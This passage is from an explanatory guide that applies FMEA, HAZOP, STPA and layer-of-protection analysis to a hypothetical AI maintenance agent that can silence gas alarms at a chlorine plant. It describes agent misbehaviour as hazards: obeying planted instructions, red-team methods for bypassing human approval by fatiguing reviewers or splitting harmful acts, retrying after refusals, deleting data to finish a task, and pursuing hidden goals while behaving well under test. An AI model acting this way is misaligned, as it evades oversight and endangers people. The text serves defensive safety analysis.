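Better weights would not fully solve this, because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". In the discussion below his article *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler writes that "all RPN numbers are nonsense" and that the three separate rankings are the essence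 of FMEA.

The car industry came to a similar conclusion slowly. The manual that AIAG (2008), an American car industry association, issued for suppliers suggested not using the RPN as the main measure of risk. Under the older rules, Quality Digest explains, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. Then in 2019 the American and German associations replaced the RPN with action priorities. Teams no longer multiply the scores but look up the combination in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the table into a one-page matrix. For severities of 9 and 10, it gives these priorities:

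| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

For a high priority, the team must either make an improvement or record a strong reason for not making one. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other. A low priority requires neither.

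To see how much the change matters, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. Of the 3,199 that were high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a team that acted only on an RPN of 100 or more would have skipped them. Real scores are not random, so the proportion at a company could be quite different.

The new table still gives the silent alarm a low priority, with scores of 10, 2 and 3. The cost code, with 4, 5 and 4, also gets a low priority, so a team that followed the table could ignore both. Wheeler instead sorts failures by severity, using occurrence only to break ties and detection only to break the ties that remain. This puts the alarm first, but it also puts a very rare failure of severity 8 above a weekly failure of severity 7. For a plant with a tank of chlorine, the simplest solution is to use the action priorities and keep the old rule that somebody must review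 every failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

### A worked table for the maintenance agent

The table below covers six failures of the maintenance agent. The scores and the existing checks are illustrative, and the priorities come from Barsalou's matrix.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S × O × D | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the wrong equipment tag | The model misreads the fault report | A working alarm goes silent | The technician may compare the tag with the detector | 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 | Medium | The alarm tool rejects any tag that is not in the fault report |
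| The agent uses an outdated manual | The search still holds the old edition | The technician calibrates the detector wrongly, and it reads too low | The technician may notice the date | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | Medium | Engineers remove old editions from the search |
| The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document | An outsider planted it in a supplier's manual | An alarm goes silent although nobody is repairing it | None until someone reads the log | 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 | High | The alarm tool requires a work order that a technician has accepted |
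| The agent reads a tool timeout as success | The alarm system answers too slowly | The log shows the alarm as restored, but it is still silent | A status light in the control room | 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 | High | The control program checks the alarm's status before the task ends |
| The agent relies on a stale memory | The plant has replaced the detector since the agent stored its note | The agent dismisses a real gas reading as a wet-weather fault | A technician may remember the replacement | 10 × 3 × 7 = 210 | High | Engineers delete the notes on a detector when they replace it |
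| The agent writes repeated work orders | It does not check for open orders | Technicians make wasted trips | None until technicians complain | 3 × 7 × 8 = 168 | Low | The work-order tool refuses a second open order for the same fault |

The repeated work orders rank second by RPN and the misread timeout ranks last, but the action priorities put the timeout in the top group and the repeated orders at the bottom. The engineers should still stop the repeated orders, because the fix is easy, but they should first deal with the alarm that is silent while the log shows it as working.

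After each change, the team scores the row again. If the control program checks the alarm's status, the detection score for the timeout might fall from 3 to 1, which would lower the priority to medium. The severity stays at 10, because a better check does not make a silent alarm less dangerous. Barsalou points out that lowering the severity usually takes a different design. At the chlorine plant, for instance, the agent's request could mute the horn but leave a light flashing beside the detector, so no request from the agent could remove the warning entirely.

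### Applying guide words to a tool call

A HAZOP team divides the system into elements, states what each is meant to do, and picks out the attributes that could vary, such as an amount or a time. It then combines each attribute with guide words to produce possible deviations. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that every guide word has a fixed meaning. "No" means the intended result does not happen at all, and "early" means something happens before its intended time. The team discusses whether each deviation could occur, what it would cause and what to do about it.

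The example is the tool call the maintenance agent uses to fetch sensor readings, and its details are again invented. The design intention is that the database returns the last 24 hours of gas concentrations from detector 4, up to the present minute.

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The network drops the connection and the result is empty | The model takes missing data as proof of a dead detector |
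| More | The database returns a year of readings | The readings crowd out the safety instructions in the model's text |
| Less | The database returns hourly averages | A five-minute burst of gas disappears into an average |
| Other than | The readings are raw electrical signals instead of concentrations | The model misjudges how much gas is present |
| Early | The agent asks while the detector is warming up after a power cut | The model diagnoses a fault in a detector that needs ten more minutes |
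| Late | The database receives new readings only every 15 minutes | The data end before the leak began |

None of these deviations appears in the FMEA table. A team can easily overlook a database query, because reading data seems harmless and the query nearly always returns something. Two of the deviations do not involve a failure. A database that stores hourly averages and updates every 15 minutes may be working as designed, so someone who asks "how can the database fail?" has no reason to list either deviation.

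Deviations in reading sensors still matter, because the agent uses the readings to decide whether to silence an alarm. The tool-call tiers let the agent read sensors freely, but the HAZOP shows that this is safe only if nothing dangerous depends on the readings. One solution is for the alarm tool to take its own live reading from the detector just before silencing an alarm, and to leave the alarm on if there is gas.

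Checking every combination takes a lot of work. If the agent has four kinds of tool call with three attributes each, six guide words produce 72 combinations, many of which will be meaningless or trivial. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can grow very quickly when analysts go into too much detail. It also notes that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, so the result depends heavily on who does the analysis.

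### Where lists of agent failures come from

People who start from a blank table tend to write down the failures they have already seen. Published lists can prompt them to think of others. In April 2025, Microsoft released one by its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe it as the product of an FMEA of current and expected agent systems. They interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across Microsoft, reviewed code and deliberately made systems fail.

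The list contains 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as an agent that takes the name of a genuine one. The other 17, such as hallucination and planted memories, already affected other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. Bryan and colleagues also separate security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society.

Their entries give impacts and sample scenarios instead of scores from 1 to 10. This is sensible because severity depends on what a particular agent can do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out severity for the same reason.

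The scenarios can suggest new rows. In one, an agent assigned to add entries to a nearly full database deletes existing entries to make room. The chlorine plant's engineers could ask what the maintenance agent might sacrifice to complete its own assignment. If they told it to keep the backlog short, it might close old work orders that nobody had carried out.

In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents, the Red Team added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes them:

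- Supply chain compromise: a plug-in or tool description from outside contains instructions, in ordinary language, that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different end.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent claims permissions it does not have, and the agent in charge does not check.
- Visual attack: an agent that works through a screen picks up commands that people would not notice, such as tiny text.
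- Session contamination: an attacker plants information early in a long task, and it biases the later steps.
- Abuse of tool protocols: a malicious server exploits the Model Context Protocol or a similar standard, for instance by overriding the instructions of a trusted server.
- Disclosure of the design: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person, which helps an attacker plan.

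Bypassing human approval, the weakness that testers exploited most consistently, was already on the 2025 list. They either wore people down with requests or split a harmful act into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft gives no figure for how often this worked, only phrases such as "very high frequency", so a team cannot convert the finding into an occurrence score. The additions all concern attackers, so they would help the plant's engineers with the planted instruction but not with the misread timeout.

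In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures that occur without an attacker. They collected traces, which are complete records of a run, from seven systems in which several agents work together on tasks such as programming. Six expert annotators refined the definitions of the failures while reading traces until they applied them consistently, with agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This produced 14 failure modes in three groups. A language model then applied the definitions to a larger set of traces, 1,642 according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

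Flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles or stopping rules, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of the result made up the remaining 23.5%. The most common single mode, at 15.7%, was repeating a completed step, which resembles the maintenance agent's repeated work orders. Disobeying the task's specification accounted for 11.8%, and approving a wrong result accounted for 9.1%.

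These figures are shares of the recorded failures, not of the tasks, so copying them into the occurrence column would be a mistake. An agent that failed once in a million tasks could have the same percentages. Most of the traces also came from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, which their makers have since replaced several times.

The list is also specific to agents that share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures are missing from Cemri and colleagues' list, and three modes on that list, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. A plant whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent would therefore need both lists, and probably some entries of its own.

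### Guessed scores and missing rows

The priorities in the worked table are less certain than they look. The team gave the misread timeout an occurrence score of 4. If they had chosen 3, its priority would have dropped from high straight to low, and nobody at the plant could say which score is right. Wheeler calls the rating of likelihood "very subjective" and never uses FMEAs for that reason. But he thinks doing one before production, when there are no data, is better than doing nothing, because it may reveal an oversight.

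For the most severe failures, the occurrence score can give almost no information. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) considers an AI system that learns to deceive its trainers, with a severity of "catastrophic" and an occurrence of "low but non-zero". That phrase could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion. Severity alone therefore decides the ranking, which may well be the right outcome, but the calculation adds nothing to it. Using a language model to assign the scores does not help much either. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people still have to check the result.

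Even a score based on good data can become invalid when the agent's model changes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to agents that carry out investigations, using three newer models. The agent approved something wrong along the way in 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 43% with Kimi K2 and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Among failed runs, the figures were 66%, 83% and 94%. Because models can differ this much, the plant's team should write the model's version beside each score and treat the score as void when the version changes.

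Omitting a failure mode is worse than scoring it wrongly, because no ranking method can rank a failure that isn't listed. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the work of two hospital teams that had each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. The teams had described the steps of the process accurately, but neither had listed omitted doses, the problem staff most often reported to the hospital's incident database. The lesson for the plant is to read the agent's logs and the old maintenance records before the first meeting, instead of relying on memory.

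A table of failure modes has no row for some harms because, as with the Mars Polar Lander, no single part fails. Suppose the plant runs two copies of the maintenance agent, and the alarm tool allows a suppression only if another detector covers the area. Detectors 4 and 5 cover the same area. One copy asks to silence detector 4 at the same moment as the other asks to silence detector 5. The tool checks each request, finds that the other detector is working, and grants both. Both agents have followed their instructions and the tool has applied its rule correctly, but the area has no alarm.

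Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes for groups of agents, one of which is acting on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. A HAZOP of each tool call would probably also miss the double suppression, since neither call deviates from its intention. STPA is more likely to catch it, because the diagram would show two controllers giving commands to the same alarm system, and the analyst has to ask how their commands could conflict.

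### Choosing between FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

Some independent evidence supports Leveson and Thomas's view that STPA finds more than older methods, though it is much weaker than their claim. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) to safety-critical software. Those using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. A 12% gain is worth having when lives are at stake, but it hardly justifies abandoning FMEA everywhere.

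FMEA is the better choice for parts with a clear function and a record of past failures, such as the sensor database, the document search and the two-hour timer. It also helps track who will fix what, and *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts it to sort alerts from deployed agents. But FMEA takes more time than its simple form suggests. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Seven of the others were not completed because people had no time.

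HAZOP works best when engineers can state exactly what a flow of data or material should produce. Much of an agent's work fits that description. For example, a query should return specific readings, and a work order should name a specific detector. The method is weakest when the intention is wrong. If the designers intended two hours of suppression for a 90-minute repair, two hours is not a deviation, and the guide words would not reveal the problem.

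STPA is preferable when a command can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances, or when several people and programs control the same thing. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as arguably more effective than HAZOP for complex systems.

If time is limited, the chlorine plant's engineers could combine the methods by starting with the agent's most dangerous command, suppressing an alarm. They could use STPA to work out when that command is unsafe and what information the agent needs before issuing it. They could then apply HAZOP to the few tool calls that supply that information, and FMEA to the databases and timers those calls depend on. They could leave the tool that orders spare parts for later.

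## Choosing safeguards and checking that they fail independently

The hazard analyses give the chlorine plant's engineers a list of ways an alarm could go silent when people need it, and the engineers now have to choose safeguards. A safeguard helps only if it works when the agent goes wrong, and a second one adds protection only if it works when the first fails.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank safeguards in a hierarchy of controls. If workers are breathing in a toxic solvent, the best option is to stop using it. The next best is to enclose the machine that uses it. Warning signs and masks come last, because they work only if people read the signs and wear the masks.

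The same reasoning puts safeguards for an AI agent in order, strongest first. The examples are invented.

| Safeguard | At the chlorine plant | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | Technicians deal with faulty detectors without the agent | Nothing on the agent's side |
| Remove the tool or permission | The agent writes work orders but has no access to the alarm system | The access settings are correct |
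| Make the error impossible | The alarm tool takes the detector's number from the fault report, so the agent never enters one | The fault report names the right detector |
| Check by fixed rule | A program refuses to silence an alarm unless another detector covers the area | The rule fits the case, and the plant's equipment record is correct |
| Check by model | A second language model reads each request and can refuse it | The second model judges the case correctly |
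| Ask a human | A technician approves each request | The technician has the facts, the time and the attention |
| Instruct the agent | The instructions forbid silencing the only working alarm in an area | The agent understands the sentence and obeys it |

The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether the popular idea of a guardrail is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI risks. The doubt is reasonable because, as the table shows, people use "guardrail" for a fixed rule, a second model and a sentence in the instructions, which differ greatly in strength.

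The safeguards in the upper rows have drawbacks. If the plant takes the alarm tool away from the agent, technicians must silence every faulty detector themselves, and operators may again get more false alarms than they can check. The plant could compromise by removing the permission only for alarms that have no backup. But leaving an agent with wide access and relying on checks from the lower rows is usually a mistake. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* makes this point about filtering an agent's actions as it runs, and adds that some harms cannot be undone once the action has been taken.

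Making the error impossible is called *poka-yoke*, or error-proofing, in Japanese manufacturing. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who taught at Toyota, developed the idea in the 1960s. In his best-known example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before they started, so that a spring left in the dish revealed the mistake. A stronger version shapes a part so that it fits only one way round.

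For an agent, error-proofing mostly means giving its tools fewer inputs. The maintenance agent cannot confuse alarm 14 with alarm 4 if the tool has no field for the number. If the tool looks up the repair time itself, the agent cannot ask for two hours for a 90-minute repair. However, error-proofing covers only mistakes that somebody foresaw, and it would not catch a wrong number in the fault report.

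Fixed rules, such as the calendar agent's rules on data flow and tool order, can cover more situations, but they still depend on the data they use.

### Why instructions come last

An instruction is the easiest safeguard to write, and for many agents it is the first one people try, but the agent has to interpret it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. It had interpreted a vague request too broadly rather than defied the user.

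An instruction also relies on the judgement it is supposed to correct. If the maintenance agent wrongly believes that a second detector covers the area, it will also think the ban on silencing the only working alarm does not apply. For this reason, *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, recommends enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, with more than the agent's own interpretation.

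### What an approval is worth

The best evidence for ranking a person below a second language model comes from coding agents, which ask for approval constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a research firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them, however long the session had lasted.

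Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace the prompts in its own product, and the testers may have been more careless than usual because they weren't risking their own projects. Other research suggests the same, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, since reviewing its actions could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

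People can still review well when the decision matters. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some agents therefore ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) discusses this option as one way to reduce fatigue.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the model check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers also missed some cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. So the ranking suits frequent, routine requests, but a person may well be the right reviewer for a rare request that comes with the facts needed to judge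 it.

The maintenance agent makes roughly four tool calls per task. If a technician had to approve every call, there would be more than 100 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless calls. If the agent asked only before silencing an alarm that has no backup, there might be two prompts a week. Each prompt could then show which area would lose its warning and who had signed in there.

### Layer of protection analysis

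Companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s as a quick way to judge whether a set of safeguards is enough. The CCPS, the process safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sets out the steps. The team picks one accident scenario and estimates how often the initiating event, the one that starts it, occurs. It lists the independent safeguards and estimates how often each fails when needed, usually only to an order of magnitude. Then it multiplies:

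frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of each independent safeguard

If the result is higher than the company tolerates, the team adds a safeguard or improves one.

Suppose the maintenance agent makes 10 wrong suppression requests a year. A rule check misses 5% of them, and a technician misses 20% of those that get past the rule check. All figures for the plant in this section are illustrative. Then 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1, so a wrong request silences an alarm about once in ten years. If the plant could tolerate only one such event in a hundred years, it would need a third safeguard that failed no more than one time in ten. Better instructions might also help by reducing the 10 requests, but they would not count as a safeguard in the formula.

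The result counts silenced alarms, not injuries. Multiplying it by the chance of a leak would not give a meaningful rate for leaks behind silenced alarms, because the agent might try to silence a healthy detector when a leak has pushed the reading to the top of its scale. If chlorine leaks once in 50 years, the chance that a leak starts in any given two hours is about 1 in 220,000. Multiplying would then put a leak behind a wrongly silenced alarm at about once in two million years, but that figure assumes that leaks and requests to silence detectors are independent.

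The CCPS guards against this by requiring each safeguard to work independently of the initiating event and the other safeguards. Companies don't always check this. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent LOPA studies of overfilled tanks to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them. Most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain, and some handled dependencies inconsistently. Some split the initiating event into small steps and treated errors in those steps as independent, which could make the event look much rarer than it was. Only one study tested how much its result changed when an input figure changed.

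### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the particle physics laboratory CERN, gives a simple formula for two safeguards:

joint failure probability = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*1 × *q*2

Here *q*cc is the probability that the common cause defeats both, and *q*1 and *q*2 are their failure probabilities when it does not occur.

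Suppose the rule check and the technician both consult the plant's equipment record, which lists where each detector is and whether it works. The record is wrong 2% of the time, and when it is, both approve a request they should refuse. The joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.03. With 10 wrong requests a year, that gives 0.3 events a year, three times the earlier estimate. Errors in the record cause about two-thirds of them.

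Adding a second technician who misses 20% and reads the same record would only reduce the total from 0.3 to 0.22. Having the rule check test the other detector directly would be better, because the record could then mislead only the technician and the total would fall to about 0.11.

Even 0.3 events a year may be far too low. In the formula, *q*cc is the share of *wrong requests* for which the record is wrong, and that could be much more than 2% because the agent reads the record too. If a bad entry caused three of the ten wrong requests, *q*cc would be 0.3 and the plant would have about three events a year.

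Sakharov separates three properties that people often confuse. Safeguards are redundant if more than one can do the job, diverse if they work in different ways, and independent if one failing does not make another more likely to fail. A program and a technician work in very different ways, but they are still dependent if both rely on the same record. At CERN's collider, different instruments can detect a fault in the particle beam, but they may all rely on the same equipment to remove the beam safely.

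An engineer can look for common causes by listing what each safeguard relies on, with the agent in the first row:

| | Equipment record | Detector's live reading | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule check | Yes | No | No |
| Second model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technician's approval | Yes | No | No |
| Two-hour timer | No | No | No |

Any column with more than one "yes" shows a possible common cause of failure. A full table would also have columns for the network, the power supply and the person who maintains the settings.

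The British regulator, HSE, is stricter than the formula. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that HSE gives no credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm. By the same logic, a technician who relies on the same record as the rule check would get no credit. The rule check alone misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 of the wrong requests, or about 0.7 events a year. That is probably too pessimistic, since the technician would catch some mistakes, but it gives the plant a good reason to fix the shared record. When engineers can't remove a dependency, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault trees, which can represent it explicitly.

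### Measuring whether checks fail together

Until recently, almost nobody had measured whether the checks on an agent's actions fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, each labeled with the correct verdict. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The table gives the share of the 560 dangerous actions that each pair of checks missed.

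| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge did almost exactly what multiplication predicts. The two judges let through nearly five times as much as it predicts.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

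*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

*P* is the share that all the checks miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, *n* is about 2.1.

Using a second judge from a different company did little to make the judges fail independently. Together, judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers on the stricter way of counting. Improving one layer's score also didn't guarantee better overall protection. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

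This is partly because some cases are hard for every judge. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, and Yang could not establish what explained the rest.

These results need care because Yang's main collections consist of authored cases rather than actions recorded from working agents, and no adversary adapted to the checks. Seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judge but states that "Independence was not established". The rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they did not cover well, and a check that misses half of the dangerous actions is a poor safeguard even if it fails independently. On another team's collection, every check missed most of the cases, and the pairs of checks that included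 the rules were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

Yang also found that five conclusions depended on whether passing a case to a person counted as catching it. At the chlorine plant, a model that refers doubtful requests to a technician adds only as much protection as the technician provides.

Anthropic's study gives rough evidence of how well a person and a model work together as safeguards. The model let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. They refused 13.6% overall, so they seem to have done worse on the commands the model missed, though with so few refusals this is a hint at most. Still, the testers added very little to the model's checks in this study.

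Designers can make a model check more independent by controlling what it reads. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation from the agent can't also mislead the check. Anthropic found that the check did worse on cases of overstepping when it also read the explanations and results. If several agents check one another, the design should name the one responsible.

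### Shared failures in alignment training

Independence matters for training as well as for checks on single actions. Alignment techniques aim to make an AI system behave as people intend, and developers often combine several in the hope that one will succeed where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

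To see which case is closer to the truth, they compared seven techniques with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to use with current models: training on people's ratings, training on another model's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to their analysis, all three could fail in these five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance to extremes or in sudden jumps.
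- Deceptive tendencies appear early in training.
- Narrow training on something harmful spreads to other behaviour.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The system carries the lessons of training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The second and third techniques could also fail if AI systems colluded.

Some combinations looked better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both could fail if training carries over badly to new situations.

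Dung and Mai's argument shows where to look for common causes but does not measure them. They call the analysis exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements. Two techniques that share a weakness may not fail at the same time. Still, Dung and Mai's conclusion fits Yang's result that judges from different companies miss many of the same cases. A buyer who chooses two suppliers for independence should ask how similarly they train their models.

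### Whether failure probabilities make sense for agents

LOPA needs a failure probability for each safeguard, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can estimate one for a system built on a language model. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, think this is usually impractical. A full probabilistic analysis needs the frequency and consequence of every possible accident. They argue that nobody can list every accident for a system this new and complex, and that an adversary who adapts will make the estimated frequencies wrong.

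They propose more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine that work without probabilities. The strategies fall into five groups, which the chlorine plant could use as follows:

- Structural: if the alarm tool loses contact with a detector, the alarm stays on.
- Reactive: a panel in the control room shows every silenced alarm, so that someone can restore it.
- Formal: the engineers use HAZOP or FMEA to find hazards before the agent starts work.
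- Against adversaries: the part of the system that reads suppliers' documents cannot reach the alarm tool.
- Multi-stage: the agent handles alarms in one low-risk building before it handles any near the chlorine tank.

In an earlier project to reduce false output from a language model, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies to be both highly promising and new to the project. The team had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas but doesn't show that the ideas reduced accidents.

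The case for using probabilities is that engineers can measure parts of the problem even if they can't measure all of it. In the earlier example, they needed about 300,000 tasks to show that the agent made less than one dangerous error in ten years. The separate figures in a LOPA are much easier to obtain. If the plant's engineers tested the rule check on 400 dangerous requests and it missed 20, they could estimate the miss rate at between about 3% and 8%. The joint miss rate is harder to measure, since even Yang's 560 cases produced only seven joint misses for the best-known pair.

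Engineers can also calculate a limit on the chance of failure without assuming independence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) does this for a hypothetical caregiving robot with three layers that must all work. The layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the chance that all three work is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08, or 0.77, however their failures overlap. The plant needs only one of its two safeguards to succeed, so the chance that both miss can't exceed the miss rate of the better one. If tests showed overall miss rates of 5% and 20%, 10 wrong requests a year would lead to at most 0.5 events, compared with 0.1 under independence. If 0.5 is acceptable, the manager doesn't need to establish whether the safeguards fail independently.

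Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilities become more useful as data accumulate, so the disagreement is partly about when to use them. Chambers reports a similar problem in industry, where data on human error are often poor and the search for a number can distract engineers from finding a better safeguard. For the maintenance agent, it makes sense to measure the checks that handle the same narrow request many times and to use non-probabilistic strategies for events that nobody has seen.

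### When failures are not random

Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that a safeguard is no more likely to fail on the agent's worst requests than on the ones used to test it. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be too eager to help, make an honest mistake, follow an instruction that an outsider planted, or pursue a goal of its own. The company said it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice, though it tests every model for this.

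The assumption is roughly reasonable for honest mistakes. It breaks down for attackers and for an agent with aims of its own, because both would have a reason to act when the safeguards were least likely to stop them. A miss rate measured on ordinary requests would then be a poor estimate of the miss rate on the requests that matter. More tests of the same kind would not help with such an agent, because it could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

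In a milder form, an agent with no hidden aim may get past the checks by trying another approach after each refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use AI assistants at work, one interviewee had refused several permission requests and watched the agent carry on with another approach. If the maintenance agent makes three attempts each time it wrongly tries to silence an alarm, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3%. The rate then rises from 0.1 events a year to 0.3. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The plant could be stricter and pass the task to a technician after the first refusal.

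Safeguards near the top of the hierarchy depend least on the agent's motives. An agent without access to the alarm system can't use it, whether the agent is mistaken, misled or pursuing a different goal. The two-hour timer will switch an alarm back on whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent has no permission to change the timer or renew the suppression by itself.

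## Reviewing the design before the agent goes live

Once the chlorine plant's engineers have chosen their safeguards, named people decide in a design review whether the agent may start work. They need entry conditions for the review, a file of evidence, and a recorded decision to approve, approve with conditions, or reject. Without these, a review easily becomes a presentation, after which everyone assumes the agent will go live.

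### The pre-startup review as a model

Process plants already have a procedure of this kind, the pre-startup safety review. US process safety law requires one before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, or an existing plant after a significant modification. The reviewers must confirm that:

- the equipment matches its design specifications;
- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
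- in a new plant, the company has carried out a hazard analysis and dealt with its recommendations, and in a modified one, it has followed its procedure for managing changes;
- everyone who will operate the process has finished training.

Reviewers usually walk through the plant instead of trusting the drawings, because a contractor may have fitted a valve backwards. Reviewers of an agent can do the same by logging in to the live alarm system and listing what the agent's account can do. The design may only allow the agent to request alarm suppression, but its account may also be able to change the two-hour timer because somebody copied the permissions from a technician's account.

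Giving the agent a working password for the alarm system is the equivalent of letting chemicals into the pipes. Before that, the engineers can run the agent on recorded faults for as long as they like.

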